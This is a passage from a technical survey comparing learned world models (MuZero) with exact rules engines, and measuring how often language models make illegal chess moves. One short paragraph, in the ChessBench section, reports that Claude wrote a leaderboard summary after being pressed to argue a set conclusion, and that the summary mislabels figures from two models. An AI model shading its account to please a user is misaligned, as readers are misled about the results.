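Wu and colleagues suggest that Othello is harder for a learned model because one move can flip pieces all over the board, whereas a Go move usually adds a single stone. This is plausible and would fit MuZero's good results in chess, where most moves change only two squares. But they didn't test it, and they trained only one model per setting, so some of the differences could be luck in training. The comparison also doesn't show whether MuZero would catch up in Othello with a larger network and many more games, though the 2019 results make this seem likely. Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the failure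 with two simulations in Go, suggesting that so little search may not be enough to learn the game's dynamics.

Niu, Pu and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaZero and MuZero in *LightZero* on Connect Four and 6×6 Gomoku, running each algorithm five times. In both games, AlphaZero needed far fewer moves of experience to reach a given level, though MuZero eventually reached a satisfactory level. They recommend using AlphaZero whenever an exact simulator is available.

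The two projects' results differ somewhat, since MuZero was not behind in 9×9 Go at 600,000 games. In both, learning the rules mostly meant extra training, and the amount varied with the game. DeepMind's MuZero reached parity at the end of a very long run, after it had already done that extra training.

### Choices in recent research

Researchers in 2026 who have a simulator mostly use it instead of a learned model. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which studies how a search should turn its values into better moves, ran its chess and 9×9 Go experiments with Gumbel AlphaZero rather than Gumbel MuZero. Using exact rules also makes such experiments easier to interpret, because errors in a learned model can't be the cause of a bad move.

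*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) concerns games in which the clock runs while the program thinks. The program commits to several moves in advance and meanwhile searches from the position in which its next decision will take effect. It reaches that position by simulating the committed moves. The paper uses AlphaZero's approach because exact simulators were available, and argues that its method is only possible with one. This claim is slightly too strong, since MuZero could also unroll the committed moves with its learned model. But every search would then start from a predicted hidden state instead of a real position, so the program could no longer check moves against the rules at the start of the search, the only place where MuZero does so.

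According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the difference between the two programs is where the search gets its model, and MuZero's risk is bias in the learned model.

### Why the top chess engines still use coded rules

Chessdom names Torch, Leela, PlentyChess and Integral as strong contenders in the 2026 championship season that Stockfish won against Reckless. All six engines search with hand-written rules.

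For the alpha-beta engines, speed settles the matter. With MuZero's 2019 network, one run of g in chess takes 16 blocks of two convolutions each. Each convolution uses 3×3 filters to connect 256 grids to 256 others over 64 squares, so a single imagined move costs

16 × 2 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 64 ≈ 1.2 billion

multiplications. At Stockfish 8's 2017 speed of about 70 million positions a second, g would need more than 80 million billion multiplications a second, before evaluating anything. A much smaller dynamics network would be faster, but it would still be competing with code that makes a move in a few dozen simple operations and never gets it wrong. Stockfish's small evaluation network also depends on the rules engine for its list of moved pieces.

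Speed isn't a reason for Leela to avoid a learned model, since it already runs a large network on every new position, but a learned model would also save it almost no time. The possible gain is the one DeepMind saw in Go, where the learned hidden states may have helped the network, but it didn't appear in chess. Leela would also need extra training and would lose exact detection of repetitions, proven mates and tablebase lookups inside the tree.

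The absence of MuZero-style engines from the top of computer chess is weak evidence about how strong they could be, because chess programmers have little reason to build them. The rules already provide an exact model of the game, and the best reported result for a learned model in chess is equal play with the exact rules.

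## How errors in a learned model grow with depth

MuZero matched AlphaZero even though its learned model was far from perfect. Such a model predicts each position from its own previous prediction, so a mistake on the second move of a line carries over into every later position. How much these mistakes weaken play depends on how often the model makes them, how far the program looks ahead and which lines the search follows.

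### The worst case

Suppose that each predicted step is wrong with probability at most e, whatever the position and the move. After H steps, the chance that the model is still on the right line is at least (1 − e)^H. If it has left that line, its predicted result can be off by at most 2, the distance from a loss (−1) to a win (+1). The error in the expected result is therefore at most

2(1 − (1 − e)^H) ≤ 2He

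| Chance of error per step | Steps | 2(1 − (1 − e)^H) | 2He |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 15 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50 | 1.85 | 5.00 |

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the (1 − e)^H part and used it to sharpen a standard result in reinforcement learning. Older proofs counted the model's full error again at every step, even on lines where it was already wrong, so their bounds could exceed the largest possible error. The simpler 2He can too, as the last row shows, but it is a good approximation while He is small.

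This formula gives the worst case, and the error is smaller in most games. A model that puts a rook on the wrong square in an easily won position will probably still predict a win. However, the formula covers only a fixed way of playing. Lobel and Parr point out that the possible loss doubles when a program uses the model to choose its moves, because the program may overrate the line it picks and underrate the best one.

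### Why search makes it worse

The formula also assumes that e is an upper limit on the model's error for every position and every move. Researchers usually measure only the average error on moves from ordinary games. A search also tries moves that nobody played in the training games, and the model may be much less accurate on those.

The search favours moves that the model overrates. Suppose White has 30 moves, all truly worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the program chooses the move with the highest estimate, which will average about 0.2. With 1,000 candidates, the highest will average about 0.32. A wider search therefore raises the estimate of the chosen move without improving the move itself. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer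 of its own model" for this reason. The effect is somewhat weaker in two-player games, because the search picks the opponent's replies by the same estimates, and overrating those replies makes the position look worse for the program.

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) shows the effect in programs that plan robot movements with a learned visual model. For each goal, the researchers used the planner's own measure to score a sequence of actions that an expert had used to reach it. If the expert's sequence scores better than the planner's choice, the search missed it. If it scores worse, the model's errors have distorted the scores, and more search won't help. Both kinds of failure occurred, depending on the task and the model. While the model's errors were small, the planners mostly failed because the search missed the right actions. Once the errors grew, the planners picked the actions that the model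 overrated most, and a larger search made this worse. Storing one set of models at lower numerical precision turned the first kind of failure into the second.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) splits the error of a MuZero-style search of fixed depth into three parts, which come from the model, the evaluation at the end of each line of play, and the limited number of simulations. Running more simulations shrinks only the third part. AlphaZero uses exact rules, which remove the model error but leave the other two.

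### Value equivalence

Instead of correct positions, MuZero's training aims at a weaker standard called value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined as follows. Take a policy π, meaning a way of choosing moves, and any function v that gives each position a score. The Bellman update of v gives each position a new score, which is the expected reward for the next move plus the expected score of the position after it:

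T_π v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next position and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. A learned model is value equivalent to the real game, for a given set of policies π and functions v, if both produce the same updates for every π and v in the set.

Suppose a model confuses two endgames that are both lost for White. If the function v gives the expected result, the confusion makes no difference, because both positions score −1. If v counts White's pawns, the confusion may matter, because the two positions can have different numbers of pawns. The more policies and functions the test includes, the fewer models pass it, and if it includes all of them, only an exact model passes.

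That last condition is stricter than a game-playing program needs. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy have the same expected result in the model as in the real environment. Many models can meet this requirement. If a model meets it for every deterministic policy (one that always plays the same move in the same position), the best play in the model is also the best play in the real environment. The paper describes a model of a small four-room maze that often moved diagonally, which the maze forbids, and still gave every policy its correct value. A learned model can therefore break the rules inside the search without harming the choice of move.

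MuZero's training does not meet the condition in that theorem. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that reducing MuZero's loss pushes the model towards correct values for a single policy, the one MuZero currently plays. Search is meant to find a better policy, and the loss does not guarantee that the model will value that policy correctly.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that MuZero's training loss can recover correct values when the learned model is deterministic, as MuZero's is. If the model samples its next state at random, the loss also penalises variation in the predicted values, so it can favour a wrong model over a perfect one. In board games without dice, such as chess and Go, the errors therefore come from limited training data and limited networks,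 not from a flawed loss.

### Decoded boards and averaged values

In a 2024 study of MuZero's search trees, revised in 2025, Guei and colleagues measured how fast the errors grow. They trained one small MuZero for each of five games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. With each, they trained a decoder to recover the board or screen from the hidden state, and compared its output with the real board or screen after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of unrolling.

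In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred by step 20. The Atari screens were worse from the start. The decoder lost the ball in Breakout and smeared the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, and the mistakes increased with each step. In all five games, the decoder was less accurate on positions from the beginning of training, when the program still played badly, than on recent ones, because the early positions were unfamiliar to the final network.

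Some of the blur may come from the decoder. The decoder could also have made the hidden states better than usual, because training it pushes the network to keep track of the whole board, which MuZero's own loss does not. The difference in playing strength was small: with the decoder, the program gained 89 Elo in Go and 49 in Gomoku over 200 games each. Atari scores rose in one game and fell slightly in the other two.

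The program in the same study plays well even though its search trees contain stones on occupied points and moves after the game is over, largely because the search averages values. The team therefore compared the unrolled values along a line with the network's values for the real positions, both singly and as means over 15 and 30 steps. Those are roughly the average depths of a search with 400 simulations and one with more than 10,000.

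In Go, the model's individual value estimates became less accurate the further it unrolled, but their means were much closer to the truth, probably because some estimates were too high and others too low. If 15 estimates have independent errors of about 0.2 each, their mean is off by only about 0.05. In Gomoku, the errors stopped growing at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the model's values were consistently too high or consistently too low, and averaging doesn't remove an error that all the values share.

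Guei and colleagues support this with an argument from the theory of tree search. If the value errors for each move average out to zero as simulations accumulate, the search still converges on the best move. The argument depends heavily on that condition, which they inferred from averages along individual lines of play. Those averages provide little evidence about the branches that a search prefers because their values are overestimated.

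The playing results are more direct evidence. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but not in the Atari games. Pong stayed at its near-perfect score throughout, while scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The depths above help explain why large searches don't hurt play in the board games. More than 25 times as many simulations only doubled the average depth, so most of the extra computation went into checking alternatives at depths where the model was still fairly accurate.

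### Moves outside the training games

If MuZero's loss covers only play under its own policy, its model should be worse at judging other ways of playing. *What model does MuZero learn?* tested this in 2023 on Breakout and two small control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). The team trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero for each task and compared the model's predicted rewards for a sequence of actions with the real ones.

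MuZero's predictions were almost perfect for one or two steps, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for its own policy and within the number of steps unrolled in training. When the researchers evaluated every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, the errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also badly misjudged the stronger policies that the same program learned later. A model that misjudges the value of a better policy can't guide search towards it.

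Next, the team removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all moves as equally promising, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model to see what the model could do by itself. This unguided search worked much better with the exact simulator than with the learned model, which gave some useful results in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the team restored the policy network, searching the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

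The policy network therefore also protects MuZero from its model's errors. In Cart Pole, value errors were smaller along the lines that the search followed with the policy network's guidance than along the lines it followed without it. None of these tasks is a board game, and the full MuZero keeps its value network, so the failures overstate how badly it would do. But the tests do show a disadvantage of learned models. When AlphaZero tries a move that its policy network rated unlikely, the rules engine still gives the correct position, whereas MuZero has to rely on its model where the model is least accurate.

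### How much search helps at play time

Errors in the model matter only if the search would otherwise have helped. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained MuZero with search on eight tasks, then compared its play with search to its play from the policy network alone. The table covers six of the tasks. Acrobot and Cheetah are simulated control tasks, Hero is an Atari game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

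| Task and measure | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go, games won against the program Pachi | 72% | 40% |
| Sokoban, levels solved | 97% | 85% |
| Acrobot, reward | 620 | 203 |
| Cheetah, reward | 886 | 840 |
| Ms. Pacman, score | 45,347 | 41,960 |
| Hero, score | 29,917 | 29,970 |

The gap in Go corresponds to about 235 points under the Elo formula. Across all eight tasks, the policy network alone reached a median of about 90% of full MuZero's performance, so in most tasks search mattered far more during training than during play.

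Extra search sometimes made results worse. In a test that excluded Go, raising the budget to 625 simulations lowered the median result by 4.7 percentage points compared with the original budget. On unfamiliar mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman, results with the learned model improved slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, they didn't start to drop until 3,125 simulations.

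Exact rules delayed the drop but didn't prevent it, because the other learned parts still made errors. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn and ignores the policy network, performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. The value network was unreliable after moves that the policy network considered unlikely. In the ordinary tests, replacing the learned model with a perfect one raised scores by a median of only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled, but that simulator also contained information that isn't on the screen, such as when the ghosts stop being edible.

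### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to search less deeply. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) uses a shallow search tree to limit how much prediction errors accumulate. A shallow tree gives up much of the benefit of search in chess or Go, where deeper search has kept improving play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the accuracy of the model's values at each depth, which would at least show a developer where to stop searching.

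Broader training data addresses the cause of these errors. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues added a term to MuZero's loss for the values of its earlier policies, which slightly improved its performance across 57 Atari games. *pico-WAM* (2026) goes further, training a model for a control task on the consequences of actions the demonstrator did not take. This raised the search's score from 43.8% to 78.4%. The models with and without the extra data predicted the results of the demonstrator's own actions about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the difference.

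In a board game, a program can supply some of this variety in self-play by deliberately playing unlikely moves. Covering the alternatives systematically requires a rules engine to compute the position after each move, and a program that has a rules engine can use it directly in the search.

### Why board games are easier, and where the risk remains

A move in Go usually adds one stone to a board that the network sees in full, so there is little to predict and nothing hidden. An Atari screen has small moving objects, and a few frames may not contain enough information to determine what happens next. The errors in Go were in both directions and largely cancelled, while those in Pong were all in one direction. Board games also gain more from looking ahead. A search that adds 200 Elo is useful even if it is inaccurate, whereas in Hero there was no gain for errors to reduce.

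Averaging helps least when a single line decides the game. If White has one winning sacrifice and Black has one correct defence, the mean over many neighbouring positions is of little use, and the policy network may have steered the search away from both moves. Long forced sequences, such as a ladder in Go (a chase across the board that one distant stone can reverse) or a series of checks in chess, have the same problem and also require the program to look many moves ahead.

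Rules that depend on history are another weak point. When training put less emphasis on the decoder, the Go network of Guei and colleagues decoded misplaced stones in a *ko* before unrolling any steps. Castling rights and threefold repetition pose the same problem in chess. None of these measurements included chess or shogi, so it is still unknown how often a strong learned model gets such positions wrong.

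## Illegal moves and lost positions in language models

MuZero can't play an illegal move, because code filters its choices on the real board. A language model that plays from text usually has no such filter. If its input is only a list of the moves so far, it has to work out where every piece stands before it can choose a legal move.

### Finding the board in a list of moves

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a small language model on chess games in which each move is written as a starting square and a destination square. In one of their examples, the game begins e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4, h7h6, and the network then receives f1 as the start of White's next move and has to supply the destination. The moves don't name the pieces, so the network has to infer that f1 still holds a bishop, that the pawn on e2 has moved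 out of its way, and that the pawn on g2 still blocks it. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6.

Some illegal moves break the rules for how a piece moves, such as moving a bishop sideways to g1. Others happen when the network loses track of the position. For example, it may move a knight from f3 after Black has captured that knight, a move that would have been legal earlier in the game. A move can also be illegal because it leaves the player's own king in check, even though the piece is where the network places it and moves correctly. To avoid this, the network has to combine the positions of several pieces, including some that have not moved for a long time.

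In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the errors on 1,000 test positions by cause, for networks that had trained on different numbers of games.

| Training games | Piece can't move that way | Path blocked | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

Language models quickly learn how each piece moves, but they need much more data to learn to account for blocked paths and checks. The test always gave the model the starting square of a piece still on the board, so it could not detect attempts to move captured pieces.

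### From legal moves to clean games

A small illegal-move rate adds up over a game. If each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of making no illegal moves in n moves is p^n. Over 40 moves, a player whose moves are legal 99.9% of the time has a 96% chance of making no illegal moves. That chance falls to 67% at 99% legality and 13% at 95%.

Real errors are not independent. In the 2021 tests, the best network left its king in check in 7 of 26 positions where the king was already in check and the player had moved another piece. It did so in none of the 835 positions where there was no check and the player moved a piece other than the king. Because errors cluster in this way, the formula underestimates the number of clean games. Suppose a player makes 400 illegal moves in 1,000 games of 40 moves, a rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, about 669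 games are clean, but if they all fall in the same 100 games, 900 are. However, an opponent who gives many checks will raise the error rate.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much probability their chess model, which has 64 million parameters, gives to moves that ignore a check. The side to move is in check on about 7% of boards, and in those positions such moves had a total probability of 2%. At that rate, a player faces 2.8 checks in 40 moves, and one who picks moves according to the model's probabilities would break this one rule in about 5% of games.

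Researchers also trained a version of the model without the training signal for replies to check, and it gave 48% of its probability to illegal replies. When they restored the signal, the model needed under 1% of the usual training text to shift about a third of its probability away from those moves. But in a smaller model, practice on replies to knight checks did not help in positions where the only legal reply was to block. The network seemed to learn how to answer particular checks more readily than it learned the general rule, which takes a few lines of code in a rules engine.

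### Othello-GPT and its chess successors

A network might get these answers right by keeping some kind of board internally, or by learning which moves tend to follow which. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these explanations using Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the enemy discs they trap. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top choice was illegal in only 0.01% of unseen positions, against 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. When the team picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on the full test was still 0.02%.

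The team then trained a small classifier to identify the state of each square from the network's internal activations. It got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with 26% for an untrained network. They also adjusted the activations until the classifier's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the stored information to predict moves.

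A version of Othello-GPT trained on roughly 110,000 championship games did much worse. Its top choice was illegal in 5.17% of positions, and the classifier got 9.4% of squares wrong.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) got better results from human chess games by using 16 million of them. The larger of its two networks, with 50 million parameters, learned only to predict the next character of a game record, yet 99.8% of its moves were legal. At that rate, 92% of 40-move games would have no illegal moves if errors were independent. A classifier read the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, but with 64 squares, that would give a completely correct board only about 77% of the time if errors were independent.

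Karvonen also erased a piece from the network's internal representation of the board while leaving the list of moves unchanged. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 41% to 92%, because the unedited network often tried to move the missing piece.

### Is it the same board every time?

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network represents the board correctly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up version of Connect Four, played on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

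"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024) proposed two tests that are stricter than checking whether a model's next move is legal. The compression test gives the network two move orders that lead to the same position and checks whether it accepts the same continuations after both, as a network with a consistent board should. The distinction test gives it two different positions and checks whether it finds the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on the compression test and 1.00 on the distinction test, measured as the share of distinguishing continuations it found. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27.

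Vafa and colleagues also had each network play whole Othello games, sometimes replacing its move with another legal one at random. The table gives the share of games that stayed legal in these 2024 tests.

| Moves replaced | Championship network | Random-game network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

The championship network made only legal moves when it chose every move in the game, because it stayed on lines it had trained on. One unexpected move was often enough to make it play illegally. The random-game network was more robust, but it had also trained on well over a hundred times as many games, so the comparison does not show whether the amount of data or its variety made it robust.

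In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each on random, engine or human games, using training sets of different sizes. Those with the largest training sets made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. The networks also played Black against an adversary, a program that always plays legally but picks whichever move makes an illegal reply most likely. More training data made the networks more robust whatever kind of games they had learned from, but the adversary got every network to make an illegal move in at least some games. The next table compares how often the adversary and an opponent playing random legal moves drew illegal moves from a network trained on 16 million human games.

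| How the game began | Random opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Opening taken from the training games | 11% | 38–39% |
| 20 random half-moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random half-moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random half-moves | 50% | 86% |

These are success rates over whole games, so the random opponent's 11% is compatible with a very high rate of legal moves. The bottom row is more worrying because half the games against a random opponent ended in an illegal move when each side had first made 30 random moves. Many of the networks also became suddenly unreliable once a game was longer than any in the training data, whereas a rules engine's accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the game.

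Balogh and Jelasity also question the role of the internal board. In one set of games, their adversary tried to confuse the classifier that read the board. When this network, which was trained on human games, then made an illegal move, the classifier's board showed that the move was illegal about four times out of five. In those cases the board could be read correctly from the network, but the network did not use it to pick the move. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's editing experiment. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity read only the last layer, whereas Karvonen's classifiers were most accurate some way before it.

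A possible fix is to train a network to output the board itself. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, did this with 10 million human games, counting a position as correct only if all 64 squares, the side to move, the castling and en passant rights and the move counters were right. Their largest networks, with about 40 million parameters, got 99.95–99.99% of positions right in new human games and 96.6–99.0% in random games of the same length. In random games played to the end, which last longer, the best network got about 80%. The networks had learned the transition rules well enough for positions like those in human games, but noticeably less well for others.

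### General chatbots

Chatbots' training data includes many chess games, but they were not trained mainly to continue game records. In August 2025, Google and Kaggle, its data-science competition site, launched the Game Arena with a three-day chess exhibition. The eight entrants, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), the models get no list of legal moves and up to three retries in a position, and a model that fails four times forfeits the game.

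*Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that all four matches on the first day ended 4–0. The Spectator called the quality of play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Four games are too few to rank two players, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says the permanent leaderboard uses more than a hundred matches for each pair of models.

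More recent figures come from ChessBench, a leaderboard by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield that is unrelated to the DeepMind dataset of the same name. *ChessBench* (2026), a document on a York University website in Toronto, reports the standings as of July 28, 2026. The leaderboard's "coherence" score multiplies the share of moves that were legal by the share of games without an illegal move. Because neither share can exceed 1, the share of games with an illegal move is at most one minus the score.

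| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move, at most | Elo on ChessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 8.5% | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 11% | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0.810 | 19% | 1149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 24% | outside the top five |
| o3 | 0.716 | 28% | outside the top five |

The true shares are probably close to these limits. The share of legal moves is close to 1, so nearly all of the shortfall has to come from the other factor.

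The document deserves some caution. In the accompanying blog post, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026) explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote the summary after the blogger had pressed it to argue that chatbots fall short of competent humans. The summary also mistakenly combines results from two models. It gives the "best model" a rating of 1149 and a forfeit rate of up to 8.5%, but the first figure belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro and the second to GPT-5.4. The table reflects results from mid-2026 and is likely to be out of date soon, since AI companies have released newer models since July.

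### Supplying the board, the legal moves or another try

Much of the variation between tests comes from what the model receives with the request for a move. *ChessArena* (2025) measured this for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the table shows how often the model's moves were legal.

| Extra information | No list of legal moves | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 98.2% |
| Earlier moves, as pairs of squares | 70.2% | 97.2% |
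| Earlier moves, in standard notation | 75.4% | 97.0% |

The list matters far more than the history, presumably because the model already has the current position in this test. Models do very badly without the position. *ChessArena* had two reasoning models play blindfold and reconstruct the board, which DeepSeek-R1 did correctly 5% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1%.

Language models can make illegal moves even when given the full board position, because they must still apply the rules to it. In spring 2024, *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles, giving each model the full position as text. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 12.7% of the puzzles with an illegal move, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so on 46.4%. Both companies have since replaced these models, but GPT-4.1 made the same type of error in 2025.

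Given a list of legal moves, a model only has to copy one correctly to play legally. At 98.2% legal moves, fewer than half of 40-move games would have no illegal moves if errors were independent, so the moves still need checking. The York document reports a larger improvement from such a list, with Claude Opus going from 8% legal moves to 73%, and treats it as decisive evidence that chatbots have no adequate internal board. It doesn't give the model's version or the set-up. Claude Opus still chose a move outside the list more than a quarter of the time, so it was also failing at something simpler than chess, perhaps the format of the answer. *ChessArena* counts unreadable answers separately, and they were more common than illegal moves at every stage of the game.

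Retries would prevent many forfeits if each attempt were independent. If a model proposes a legal move 68.4% of the time, all four attempts that the Game Arena allows would fail in only 1% of positions, and 67% of 40-move games would finish without a forfeit, compared with practically none with a single attempt. Independence is least plausible when a model has misplaced a piece, because its next attempt is likely to start from the same wrong board.

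Each of these aids restores part of a rules engine. Even letting the model retry requires code that recognises illegal moves. Developers can go further and have code filter every move, or train the model to track the board, as DeepMind has done with its multi-action-value model.

### Legal but weak

A program that picks legal moves at random never breaks a rule, but nearly anyone who has learned chess can beat it. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 language models against such a program. The models could ask for the list of legal moves before choosing, but only the strongest reasoning models beat the random player reliably. In games against a chess engine, o3 on its low reasoning setting rated about 758.

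Strength can also drop sharply while most moves stay legal. In 2024 Karvonen's larger network won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when the games began with 20 random moves. Losing track of the board doesn't fully explain the drop. The network had apparently also been predicting the moves of weak players, since strong players don't open with random moves. Karvonen found a direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the players' skill, and shifting the numbers in that direction raised the win rate after random openings to 43.2%.

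The ChessBench standings also show that legality and strength can differ, since GPT-5.4 ranked first for coherence but only fourth for Elo. The York document attributes the low ratings to illegal moves, but a rough check using its own figures suggests that they explain only part of the gap. If Gemini 3.1 Pro forfeits 19% of its games, the upper limit, and scores 50% overall against opponents of its own rating, it scores 0.5/0.81, or 62%, in the games it completes. That corresponds to 83 Elo points, so without forfeits it would rate around 1230. Most of the gap between Gemini and a strong club player would remain, and closing it would require choosing better legal moves.

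## Language models trained to replace the rules engine

General chatbots learn the rules of chess incidentally, from whatever games their training text contains. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (December 2024, revised 2025), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at DeepMind set out to teach a language model the rules deliberately. They trained a transformer to do everything a rules engine does, but in text, and then ran a look-ahead search on top of it.

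The multi-action-value model (MAV) has 2.7 billion parameters and plays chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex. It uses the architecture of Google's Gemini models but was trained from scratch only on game text, so it can't hold a conversation.

### What MAV writes

Each training example begins with a short header of commands that specify the game, the inputs and the required outputs. A full chess example then gives a position and a move. MAV writes the board after the move, a list of the legal moves from that position with a value for each, and finally the best move. If the game is over, it writes the result in place of the list. A single output therefore provides both the evaluation and everything a search normally gets from a rules engine.

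The values come from Stockfish 16. The team converted its scores to winning chances with the formula Ruoss and colleagues used for their searchless network, then divided the range into 64 bins.

The legal moves appear in random order, so a model that skips one can still add it later. If the order were alphabetical, a model that skipped the rook move a1–a4 and went on to a1–a5 could not add the missing move.

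MAV ends its output with the best move, which it learns to choose by imitating Stockfish. This addresses the problem of aimless play in won positions, which Ruoss and colleagues had needed Stockfish's help to solve. MAV can therefore finish a game without an engine. It also needs only one call per position, while the older network needed one for every legal move.

Labelling the training data took at least 136 years of Stockfish time. The data has 3.1 billion chess positions with 54.3 billion move values, plus 1.2 billion Chess960 positions. Stockfish spent one second on most positions and 15 seconds on some.

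### A board that people can read

Unlike MuZero's hidden state, MAV's board is text that a person or a program can check, and training penalises every wrong square. If MAV makes no mistakes, it writes the same text for a position whichever order of moves led there. A search using MAV could therefore keep a transposition table or look up positions in an endgame tablebase, which MuZero's search cannot do.

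Errors in a written board are also easy to count. Schultz and colleagues tested MAV on positions from Lichess puzzles and on boards filled with random pieces, including positions that could never occur in a game.

| Measure | Puzzle positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen best move is legal | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Listed moves that are legal | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Legal moves that appear in the list | 100.0% | 99.7% |
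| Board after a move is entirely correct | 100.0% | 99.6% |

These rates are far better than the chatbots', partly because MAV receives the current board as text at every step and doesn't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves. Its results on random boards show that it isn't relying on familiar positions.

The rates are still averages over positions that the researchers chose, whereas a search favours lines of play that the model overrates, perhaps because it has written out the board position incorrectly.

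### Tree search without a rules engine

The team used MAV in a version of AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search. Ordinary code keeps the tree, the visit counts and the averages. When a simulation reaches a new position, the code sends MAV the text of the previous position and the move just chosen. MAV returns the new board, its legal moves and their values. The code stores the board as text so that later simulations can continue from it, and uses the value of the best move as the value of the position.

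MAV has no separate policy network, so the program turns the move values into probabilities for the PUCT formula:

P(a) = 0.95 · e^(Q(a)/0.1) / Σ e^(Q(b)/0.1) + 0.05/L

Q is a move's predicted winning chance, L is the number of legal moves, and the sum covers the five moves with the highest values. All other moves get only the last term. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the best five have values of 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. Their probabilities are about 41%, 25%, 15%, 9% and 6%, and each of the other 25 moves gets 0.17%. A winning sacrifice that MAV ranks sixth therefore has little chance of getting a simulation below the top of the tree. The team varied the constant 0.1 as the game progressed, so the actual probabilities differ from move to move.

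MAV provides the list of legal moves even for the position on the real board, where MuZero relies on code. Unlike MuZero, it can therefore play an illegal move in a game. If 99.9% of its moves are legal and errors are independent, it would do so in about 4% of 40-move games.

Language models sometimes produce garbled output, so a small program called a parser reads each of MAV's answers. If an answer doesn't follow the expected format, the parser gives the position a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it. Schultz and colleagues go too far when they describe the search as robust to hallucinations for this reason, because the parser checks only the format. A board on which a captured pawn is still standing can pass this check. MAV then lists moves and values for that board, and the extra pawn remains in every later position in that line.

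Discarding a garbled position can also cause errors. If that position follows the opponent's best reply, the search misses the reply and overrates the move before it.

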